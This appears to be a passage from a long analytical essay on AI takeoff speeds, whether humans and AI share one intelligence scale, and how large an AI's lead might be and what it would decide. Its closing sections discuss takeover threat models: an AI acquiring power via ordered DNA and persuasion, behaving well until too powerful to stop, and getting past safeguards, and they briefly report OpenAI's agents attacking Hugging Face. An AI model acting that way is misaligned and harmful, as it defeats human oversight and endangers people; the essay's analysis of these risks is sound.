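In the third stage, AI keeps improving its own taste. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each advance comes sooner than the last, even with the same chips. Otherwise, progress slows after the initial burst, as in the example with r at 0.8.

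Nobody has a good measure of research taste, so this part of the model is hard to check. In simulations that match METR's estimate for November, AI typically already has the taste of a median researcher. That would be consistent with METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, if median researchers seldom make them either. The date SAR arrives also depends on how recent the acceleration is assumed to be. When the forecasters kept only simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.2 times in May as well as 1.7 times in November, SAR arrived later, because progress in those simulations was accelerating more slowly than in the others.

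### Christiano's argument for a gradual start

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build AI that is moderately good at it. The acceleration would therefore start early and build gradually, rather than begin suddenly when a single system crossed a threshold. He still expected progress to become very fast. His test for this gradual takeoff was whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

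METR's report fits the first half of this argument well. Progress at Anthropic sped up while AI was still an assistant, long before it could do the research alone.

Christiano expected a long economic boom before the fastest growth, but that boom has yet to happen. World output is growing by about 3 per cent a year, and it would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year to double in four years. If ASI arrived in 2027, as he now thinks possible, it would come before the boom. The acceleration would then seem sudden to almost everyone outside AI companies, where it would have been gradual.

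### How far is it from SAR to ASI?

SAR is better than people at AI research, but ASI has to be far better than the best people at nearly everything. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in "narrow" abilities than in "broad" ones. The loop requires AI to get better only at improving AI software, which is mostly work that a computer can check. An AI could become superhuman at that without learning to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty.

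The loop could also stall within AI research. Suppose building a model has two necessary stages, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that stage's computing power to zero, the total falls only by half. Other improvements soon reach a limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at most double its efficiency. Some of the best algorithms help only very large models, so a company with fixed hardware might discover them but be unable to benefit. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates sharply until the parts that AI can't improve slow it down.

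Narrow progress could still become broad if automated researchers found a way for AI to learn from as few examples as a person needs. The same system could then quickly learn medicine, law or diplomacy. Forecasters who expect ASI soon after SAR generally expect a discovery of this kind, but nobody can tell in advance how hard it will be to make.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. A simpler model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software can drive an explosion without more hardware. Ege Erdil considers that unlikely in the next three years.

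The value of r matters much more if ASI is far beyond SAR. Suppose A is doubling every two months when SAR arrives, and β is 0.5. If ASI is five doublings away, reaching it takes about nine months with λ at 0.6 and about a year with λ at 0.4, so even a fading loop reaches ASI quickly. If ASI is 20 doublings away, it takes less than two years with λ at 0.6 and seven years with λ at 0.4. No published measurement shows which distance is closer to the truth, or whether better software on the same chips could reach ASI at all.

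## Can humans and AI be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

People who expect machines to rise far above humans often draw intelligence as a horizontal line. A mouse sits near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, the village idiot and, right beside him, Albert Einstein. The line continues far to the right, leaving room for AI. Accepting this picture means accepting the second step of the argument for human obsolescence, that humans and AI can be ranked on a single scale.

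### The line from mouse to Einstein

The picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences, he explains that he drew it to correct the impression that the gap between a dull person and a genius is the whole range of intelligence. He says people get this impression because they deal socially only with other people. When he showed the line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved that end for imaginary minds, such as a brain the size of Jupiter.

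Bostrom used the same line to claim that AI would move quickly through the human range and keep going. In a talk quoted by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, he imagined AI reaching the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and then the village idiot. Moments later, it passes the physicist Edward Witten.

It isn't clear what distance along the line measures. Yudkowsky puts Einstein next to the village idiot because their brains have the same parts, which makes them neighbours "in the space of brain designs". But most viewers will take the line to show ability, and a small difference in design can make a large difference in ability. An engine with a cracked gasket has almost the same design as a sound one but runs far worse. Engineers whose own engine ran that badly might still be years from building a good one.

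Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, called it "superficially plausible" that AI would cross the range of human ability quickly because human brains are similar (Grace 2015, *Making or breaking a thinking machine*). She then looked at how long computers had taken to cross that range. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating the world champion Garry Kasparov (Grace 2015, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*). Scott Alexander, writing on his former blog, Slate Star Codex, found her evidence convincing, since computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to outstanding in field after field. Yudkowsky later conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

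AI progressed much faster in mathematics than in chess, going from unreliable addition to famous open problems in about three years. The time AI takes to cross the human range seems to depend on the subject, which is hard to fit with a single scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky's original point still holds, because nothing in these records suggests that Einstein is near the limit of what a mind can do. But the scale has no units, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says there is "no good global metric" for comparing the abilities of different organisms.

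### What the g factor can rank

The best evidence for a single scale comes from psychology. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, memory, arithmetic and visual puzzles. They summarise it with the g factor, the single weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. It typically accounts for somewhat less than half of that variation, and narrower abilities and chance account for the rest.

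The g factor describes how people differ. People all have the same kind of brain, so whatever helps with one mental task often helps with others. Similarly, adults with long arms usually have long legs, so a single size score predicts both fairly well. But a score based on human limbs would poorly predict the limbs of a kangaroo, which has enormous hind legs and short arms.

Among people, skill at arithmetic predicts a good vocabulary, but a pocket calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic and has no vocabulary. Journalists who give a chatbot an IQ test make a less obvious mistake of the same kind, because they assume that links between abilities in people also hold for machines. A large vocabulary is a sign of good reasoning in a person who had to learn each word from a few examples, but a much weaker sign in a system trained on a large part of the internet.

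### A formula for universal intelligence

The researchers Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to human brains. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from a definition in words: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

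- **π** (pi) is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, meaning any task or game that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent observations and rewards. One of the paper's examples is a game of guessing how many heads will come up when two coins land.
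- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- **Υ(π)** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total.

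Legg and Hutter say that their measure of intelligence allows direct comparisons between agents "on a single scale". A specialist such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, would have a tiny total score, because it would earn a very high reward in the chess environment and almost nothing elsewhere. Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if someone had changed the rules.

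Nobody can calculate an exact score on that scale, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, proposed a way to estimate the score but acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward. The human score is also unknown. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people, whose brains are largely specialised for handling human senses, would do much better than some existing learning algorithms.

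The weights are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that a program of 100 bits or fewer can describe, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. Running a hospital takes far more than that to describe, so skill at it would hardly affect the score.

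Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. Occam's razor is a rule for forming beliefs, and someone could follow it and still care more about hospitals than about coin games.

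The weights also depend on which programming language describes the environments, since a task that takes a short program in one language may need a long one in another. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the language could change the ranking, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved that, with a contrived choice of language, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. They call the measure, which Hutter co-invented, "entirely subjective". No engineer would choose the languages in their proofs, but nobody has found a principled way to rule them out.

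### When the weights stop mattering

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. In one language, X takes 3 bits to describe and Y takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In another language, X takes 5 bits and Y takes 3, so the weights are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X weighs 1/8 and Y 1/32 | Score if X weighs 1/32 and Y 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
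| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.103 | 0.131 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.148 | 0.148 |

A scores higher than B with the first set of weights and lower with the second. A scores higher only if X counts more than two and a third times as much as Y, and no fact about the two agents determines whether it should. If A is a machine and B is a person, asking which is more intelligent amounts to asking how much each task matters.

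C earns more than A and B in both environments, so it ranks first with any positive weights. The researchers' definition of ASI describes a system like C, because "virtually every cognitive task" requires many separate comparisons. Engineers could make these comparisons one at a time, using rating points for chess and error rates for diagnosis, without converting one into the other.

The word "virtually" allows exceptions, so the ranking can again depend on how the tasks are weighted. If a machine is ahead of a human by 0.3 on 99 of 100 tasks and behind by 0.3 on the last, it still ranks first unless the last task carries more than half the total weight. Someone who cares about little besides that task could reasonably rank the human higher.

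A definition of ASI also has to specify a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in at least one. For any two agents that behave differently, a computer could simulate an environment where, once their actions diverge, one choice is rewarded forever and the other is punished. A superintelligence would do worse than a person of very low intelligence in an environment that rewarded only that person's mistakes. Such environments have nothing to do with medicine or engineering, so the proof is no practical obstacle to ASI.

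The second step of the argument for obsolescence therefore doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. If ASI arrives, humans will score below it on nearly every test. Before then, a single scale matters much more. An AI that leads in some fields and trails in others is like A, and anyone who says it has "passed" humans has chosen how much weight to give each field.

### Is any intelligence general?

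Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known attack on the single scale in 2017. He argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because minds combine many kinds of thinking and each species has its own mix. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. This shows that two species can each be better than the other at something, but it doesn't rule out a mind that is better than both at everything. A computer can already store the location of every acorn in a forest.

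Kelly's better argument was that engineers always face trade-offs, so no machine will be the best at everything. That's probably true of any one machine with fixed resources. But AI only needs to be better than people, whose brains run on about 20 watts. A data centre can run one program for chess, another for proofs and a third to choose between them, and it can draw a million times as much power as a brain.

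François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He said that most AI tests measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, over a specified range of tasks. Large language models look much less impressive by that standard. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while a leading model trains on more than ten trillion word fragments, roughly 100,000 times as much.

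Chollet's definition is useful for predicting how a system will handle something new. It matters less for predicting obsolescence, because an employer who needs a contract translated won't ask how many examples the translator learned from. A model's training, though inefficient, also happens only once, and the company can then run as many copies as its chips allow.

The same dispute became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human minds are highly specialised and seem general only because people can't conceive of the problems they are unable to think about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis wrote that every finite system has to specialise to some degree, but that a brain could in principle learn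 anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people had invented chess and built jet airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered that they disagreed mainly about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything a computer can. But the person would be hopelessly slow at most problems, and LeCun thought efficiency mattered more than what was possible in theory.

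Hassabis and LeCun were both largely right, since Hassabis was describing what a brain could learn eventually and LeCun what it does well in a reasonable time. Machines could outclass humans on either view. If human minds are as specialised as LeCun says, there are more ways for machines to exceed them. He has long expected machines to surpass people in every domain eventually, and doubts only that language models will do it.

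*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, raises a problem for theories of an intelligence explosion. A graph of intelligence growing exponentially has intelligence on its vertical axis, which requires ranking all intelligences. Economists avoid some of this problem by plotting software efficiency instead, since the computing power needed to reach a given test score is a real quantity, but they still have to choose the test.

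### One factor among language models

AI models' abilities are correlated, although Kelly's argument might lead readers to expect them to vary independently. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) analysed dozens of publicly available language models' scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three components together for about 97 per cent. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, writing in the journal *Intelligence* the same year, found a general factor across 591 models. They were reluctant to call it intelligence, because the scores might reflect what the models had absorbed in training more than an ability to solve new problems.

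AI models' test scores share a common factor because training a larger model on more text usually improves its performance in history, French and algebra at the same time. Models that differ mostly in size and amount of training text will therefore rank in much the same order on each subject.

This lets researchers rank models against each other, but it doesn't put people on the same scale, because the factors found among models and among people come from different populations and combine the tests in different proportions. Even among models, a single scale is becoming less adequate. When Epoch AI analysed its collection of benchmarks in 2025, it found a second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models high on it, mostly Anthropic's, were good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at vision and mathematics than their overall level suggested.

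The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes one line from the start. It borrows a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for capability, C, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty, D, and one for steepness, a. The predicted score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 150 should get half of it right, one at 160 should get 73 per cent, and one at 140 should get 27 per cent. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

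The method is good at tracking the pace of progress, and METR used a version of it for this in November. But it hides differences between models. On two equally hard and equally steep benchmarks, a model that scores 80 per cent on one and 40 per cent on the other gets about the same index value as a model that scores 60 per cent on both. If the benchmarks are programming and medical diagnosis, that difference should matter a great deal to a hospital.

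The index also reflects only the tests that go into it, and its two highest scorers still failed when Epoch tried them on its own staff's work. The scale is arbitrary, like degrees Celsius, because Epoch set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A gap of 20 points is therefore meaningful, but it is meaningless to say that one model is 15 per cent more intelligent than another, or "1,000 times smarter".

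### An uneven profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people more directly. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
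|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Few people could have a profile like GPT-5's. It got full marks in mathematics but none for storing what it learned, which in a person would suggest severe amnesia. Its total of 57 per cent depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. GPT-5 would score 97 per cent if only the first three counted, and 32 per cent if storing memories counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest.

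This framework captures the progress of 2026 poorly because it measures how close a system is to an educated adult and can't record how far it has gone past one. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics, so a model that solves problems no mathematician could solve can't score higher. The zero for storing memories fits Patel's complaint that current models still can't learn properly on the job.

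OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at one kind of work and 25 per cent at another, which shows the same unevenness within a single profession. A good human engineer could probably do both.

### What the Riemann proof says about other fields

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the most ambitious recent use of the single scale. On 22 November 2026, he argued that AI's remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence", as quoted by Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*. He wrote that AI still needs "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" before it greatly surpasses people in every field. His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

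Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it would explain a great deal about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude.

The proof appears to be correct. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. They used several independent checking programs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks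 and found no errors.

A Lean check shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it doesn't explain why. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

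Alpöge spent about six weeks on the project and steered it towards a promising approach. Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The achievement is still enormous. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis and got only a partial result. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime. OpenAI's model proved that version in October, and Keating called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

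Wang argues that the hardest problems in nearly every major field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so a system intelligent enough to prove it is intelligent enough to solve them all. In Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he says many physicists would call the discovery of the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis.

Ranking humans and AI on one scale assumes that problems from every field can be put in a single order of difficulty, and that whoever solves a hard one can solve all the easier ones. People don't fit this assumption, even though those who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others (the g factor). A great number theorist may be a poor negotiator. AI models fit the assumption even less well, as the uneven record of OpenAI's agents shows.

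Wang could reply that such failures come from missing know-how and poor connections to data and tools. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he says that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in earlier fields either. But if every failure counts as missing know-how, no result could show that a model lacks intelligence. A fairer test would give a model the documents, tools and weeks of practice that a new employee gets, and compare its work with an expert's. If the model still fell short, Wang would need another explanation.

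Wang has some evidence. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems in a mathematics competition for American school pupils. Wang took this as a sign that models were already intelligent enough for most office work, and over the next two years they became very good at programming and cybersecurity. The common factor among language models also gives some reason to expect that a model strong in one subject will be strong in others.

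Programming and cybersecurity have the same advantage as mathematics, in that a computer can check many of the results. The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, since mathematicians settled its wording long ago. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes has to wait to see whether patients have them. Two diplomats may never agree on what a good treaty would look like.

The atomic bomb is an awkward example for Wang. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. If the physics was homework, it wasn't what made the bomb slow and expensive to build. Most of the job was what Wang calls plumbing and experimentation, and an AI that had mastered the theory would still have needed the plants.

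Wang's inference looks strongest for AI research, which he calls much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. But it is harder to check whether an experiment is worthwhile than whether a proof is correct. On Wang's scale, designing an AI test ought to be far easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, yet METR found none of the tests that models designed for it that autumn useful. Those models were not the internal version of Claude that worked on the proof, so the comparison isn't exact.

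## How large could the gap be, and what would it decide?

An AI that beats people at every task might beat them only narrowly, but the third step of the argument for human obsolescence depends on a lead so large that little else matters. The best-known figure for that lead comes from Masayoshi Son, founder and head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024), he told shareholders that ASI would be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" and would arrive in about ten years.

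In December 2025, Son used a goldfish to explain the number to South Korea's president. He said the human brain is 10,000 times ahead of a goldfish's, but with ASI "we will become fish" (Lee and Hotham, 2025, *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*). Two years earlier, he had used the goldfish to warn people who refused to use AI. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) reports that he asked an audience, "Do you want to be a goldfish?"

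### Ten thousand times what?

Son has changed both the multiple and the baseline. In 2017 he predicted that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). By October 2023 he expected AGI to be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity (Reuters, 2023). If intelligence could be added up across eight billion people, that would be 80 billion times the intelligence of one average person. Eight months later he wrote "ten thousand times". If he meant 10,000 times one person, the new figure was one eight-millionth of the old one.

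He was less definite in 2026. Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială* reports that in a June interview he expected superintelligence within two years. But he said AI would overtake people in 70 to 80 per cent of fields and might be ten times better than an ordinary person in many of them. When a podcast host later reminded him of the 10,000 figure, he replied that, however anyone defines it, AI that was 1,000 times smarter would certainly start to innovate. The headline of Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a Chinese report of the podcast interview, presented this as a forecast of 1,000 times.

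No experiment could tell these figures apart. A multiple only makes sense on a scale with equal units and a true zero, such as weight. Finishing places in a race have neither, so the runner in second place isn't twice as slow as the winner. IQ scores are similar, because psychologists rank people by their test results and then assign scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. An IQ 1,000 times the average would be 100,000, which is 6,660 standard deviations above average. The top scorer among eight billion people should be a little over six standard deviations above average.

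Junichi Miyakawa, who runs SoftBank's telecoms company, repeated the figure of 10,000 in 2024. In the same speech, he said that IQ tests could no longer measure such intelligence, according to SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024), so it is unclear how anyone arrived at the figure.

The number may come from comparing neuron counts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a small fish's has roughly ten million, a ratio of nearly 10,000. But an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, and few people would call it three times as intelligent.

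Some of the qualities that make an AI useful do support multiples:

| Quantity | What a 10,000-fold advantage would mean | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A 40-hour week of thinking takes 14 seconds | The quality of the ideas |
| Number of copies | 10,000 tax returns prepared at once | The accuracy of each return |
| Working memory | 10,000 documents in view instead of one | The skill of the reader |
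| Cost per task | A $500 contract review costs five cents | The quality of the review |

These advantages can also multiply. A hundred copies that each work 100 times as fast as a person do 10,000 times as much work in a day, at least on tasks that divide neatly. But given enough time, people might still be able to do everything the copies can.

### What a lead is worth in chess

Chess ratings show what a gap can mean without a multiple. The Elo system predicts a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

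expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess engine Stockfish a rating of about 3700, more than 800 points above the human record of 2882. If D is 800, the player's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 99 per cent.

The difference between two ratings is meaningful but their ratio isn't, as with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Stockfish's rating is 1.28 times the human record. If officials gave every player an extra 1,000 points, that ratio would fall to 1.21, but the formula would still predict the same results.

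Son's number would make sense as betting odds. In chess, odds of 10,000 to one correspond to a lead of 1,600 rating points, roughly the gap between Magnus Carlsen, who set the human rating record, and a casual club player rated 1280. Carlsen would win practically every game, but his skill at chess wouldn't give him power over the club player outside the game.

Greater skill helps only when the opponent misses good moves. Even a lead like Stockfish's in chess wouldn't help at noughts and crosses, because a careful ten-year-old can learn to play perfectly, and perfect play by both sides produces a draw.

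### Playing without a queen

Real conflicts rarely start with equal forces, so games in which the stronger player gives up pieces are more informative. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicted that a grandmaster rated 2500 would reliably crush AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, if it started without its queen. The paper rated AlphaZero at about 3500 and subtracted roughly 200 points for each pawn's worth of material, so losing the queen would bring it down to about 1500.

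Volunteers have since trained versions of the open-source engine Leela for games like this. The bots have played more than a million of these games online, including 698,000 without a queen, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

In early 2026, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, offered $300 to the first strong player to outscore a version of Leela that gave up its queen for a knight over 30 games. Most players would resign in such a position. Leela scored over 86 per cent against strong players in the first 300 games. Kaufman then gave its opponents an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games on those terms, and that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best at fast chess, outscored Leela, 20 to 14.

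A queen is worth about nine pawns and a knight about three, so by AlphaZero's arithmetic this handicap should leave an engine at about 2300. Leela performed at about 2580, so the calculation underestimated how far skill can make up for lost material, but only by about 280 rating points.

These were blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. Kaufman is sure that Leela would do noticeably worse with every extra minute. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, which gives a hurried player plenty of chances to blunder.

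In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, describes easily beating Stockfish when the engine started without a queen. titotal swapped pieces at every opportunity, which increased the relative lead in material. The lead was 30 per cent at the start (39 points against 30) and 50 per cent once both sides had lost their bishops and knights (27 against 18). The swaps also left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

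Stockfish assumes its opponent will reply well, so it seldom plays a move that relies on a mistake. The versions of Leela built to play with missing pieces trained against programs that imitate human players, and learned which mistakes people make. Enough extra material can still defeat them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* includes an account by a near-beginner who gave up after losing repeatedly to Leela without its queen, but eventually beat it when it was missing both bishops and both knights.

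Chess leaves out options that could help either side in a real conflict. A reader replying to *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* pointed out that a clever player with few resources would avoid an early fight and instead look for allies, hide, or gather strength in secret. But humans might be able to change the rules or switch off the computer, which a chess player can't do.

### The case that a large gap decides almost everything

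A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same broad design. Yet there are eight billion people, and they decide how much forest the few hundred thousand remaining chimpanzees keep. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

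Yudkowsky has compared fighting a superintelligence to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. An eleventh-century general could count the soldiers and horses on both sides and expect to win, because he wouldn't know about aircraft. If Yudkowsky is right, any list of things a superintelligence couldn't do is unreliable, because the people writing it can't account for technologies they haven't thought of.

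*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* suggests that AI could win a struggle for control of the future while remaining worse than people in some fields. Its analogy is the chess engine Stockfish, which beats every human player even though people understand some positions better than it does.

The history of our own species weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. For most of the past 300,000 years, people were scarce and used stone tools, though their brains were about as large as ours. They came to dominate the planet only after they accumulated knowledge, took up farming and organised in large numbers. Intelligence was probably necessary, but it clearly wasn't enough to make this happen quickly.

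Yudkowsky's side can reply that AI could start with most of what people have ever written down, rather than with stone tools, and that its copies could share new discoveries within seconds. This is a good reason to expect AI to progress faster than early humans did. How much faster depends on how much it can learn by reading and thinking, and how much it has to find out by experiment.

### Where thinking faster stops helping

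Son also applied his multiple to traffic accidents, writing that ASI could cut them to a ten-thousandth of today's level. At 30 miles an hour, Britain's Highway Code allows nine metres for a driver to react and 14 for the car to brake. A driver who thought 10,000 times as fast would save almost all of the nine metres, but the car would still need 14 metres to brake. A better driver would also notice the child behind the parked van and slow down earlier, which might prevent far more accidents than quick reactions would. But putting such drivers on the road would still mean replacing more than a billion vehicles.

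Medicine has similar limits. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so even an AI that picked only drugs that would succeed would get only about ten times as many useful drugs from the same number of trials. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years must also run for five years. A cleverer scientist might find a blood test that predicts survival sooner, but someone would first have to show that the test was accurate, probably with long trials or records of past ones.

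In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the errors double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times as accurately would extend a useful forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because very small errors grow fastest. Meteorologists think detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks.

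The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI won't win by playing "3-dimensional chess", partly because prediction is difficult. If politics and war are anything like the weather, a plan with 50 steps will go wrong early, whoever made it.

Chaos limits long plans much more than it limits quick responses, though, and a planner that can respond quickly doesn't have to foresee everything. A pilot can't predict each gust of wind but lands safely by correcting the plane's course faster than the wind disturbs it. An AI that reacted within milliseconds to every market and news report could do well in a world it couldn't forecast.

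### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate capability from power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world around it. A brilliant financial planner without access to a bank account has capability but not power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can hold back capability for long, so they want companies and governments to limit power with restricted permissions, audits and other safeguards.

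They also expect a smaller gap than Bostrom or Yudkowsky does. They think the fair comparison is between AI and a team of trained experts with computers, because people have always extended their abilities with tools. They predicted that AI would not greatly outperform such teams at forecasting events like elections, because much of what decides these events is unpredictable.

Those who fear a large gap answer that a sufficiently capable system could acquire power. Yudkowsky has imagined an AI with only an internet connection ordering custom-made DNA from laboratories and persuading someone to mix the results. People may also hand over power because doing so is profitable, since a company that lets AI sign contracts will move faster than one that waits for a manager to sign them. Restrictions on access already fail sometimes, as OpenAI found in 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

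Narayanan and Kapoor think companies have good reasons not to be reckless. They note that self-driving car businesses with poor safety records fell behind. That is reassuring when failures are visible and the world can recover from them, as when OpenAI noticed what its agents had done and paused some of its work. But a system far more intelligent than its supervisors might behave well until it had too much power for anyone to stop it, leaving no early failures to learn from.

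The size of the gap therefore affects how well safeguards work, even if it doesn't determine who has power at the start. Some safeguards work only if an AI doesn't know how to get past them, and a much more capable AI is more likely to know how. But a large lead in ability doesn't by itself get the AI past the safeguards or show that it would try to.

### How people differ from goldfish

Unlike goldfish, which can't tell their owners that the water is too warm, people can talk to AI. This difference should last, because models learn from human language and even a superintelligence could presumably still understand it. But people may eventually be unable to follow an AI's reasons. They would then have to trust its summary, and might not know whether they were getting what they wanted.

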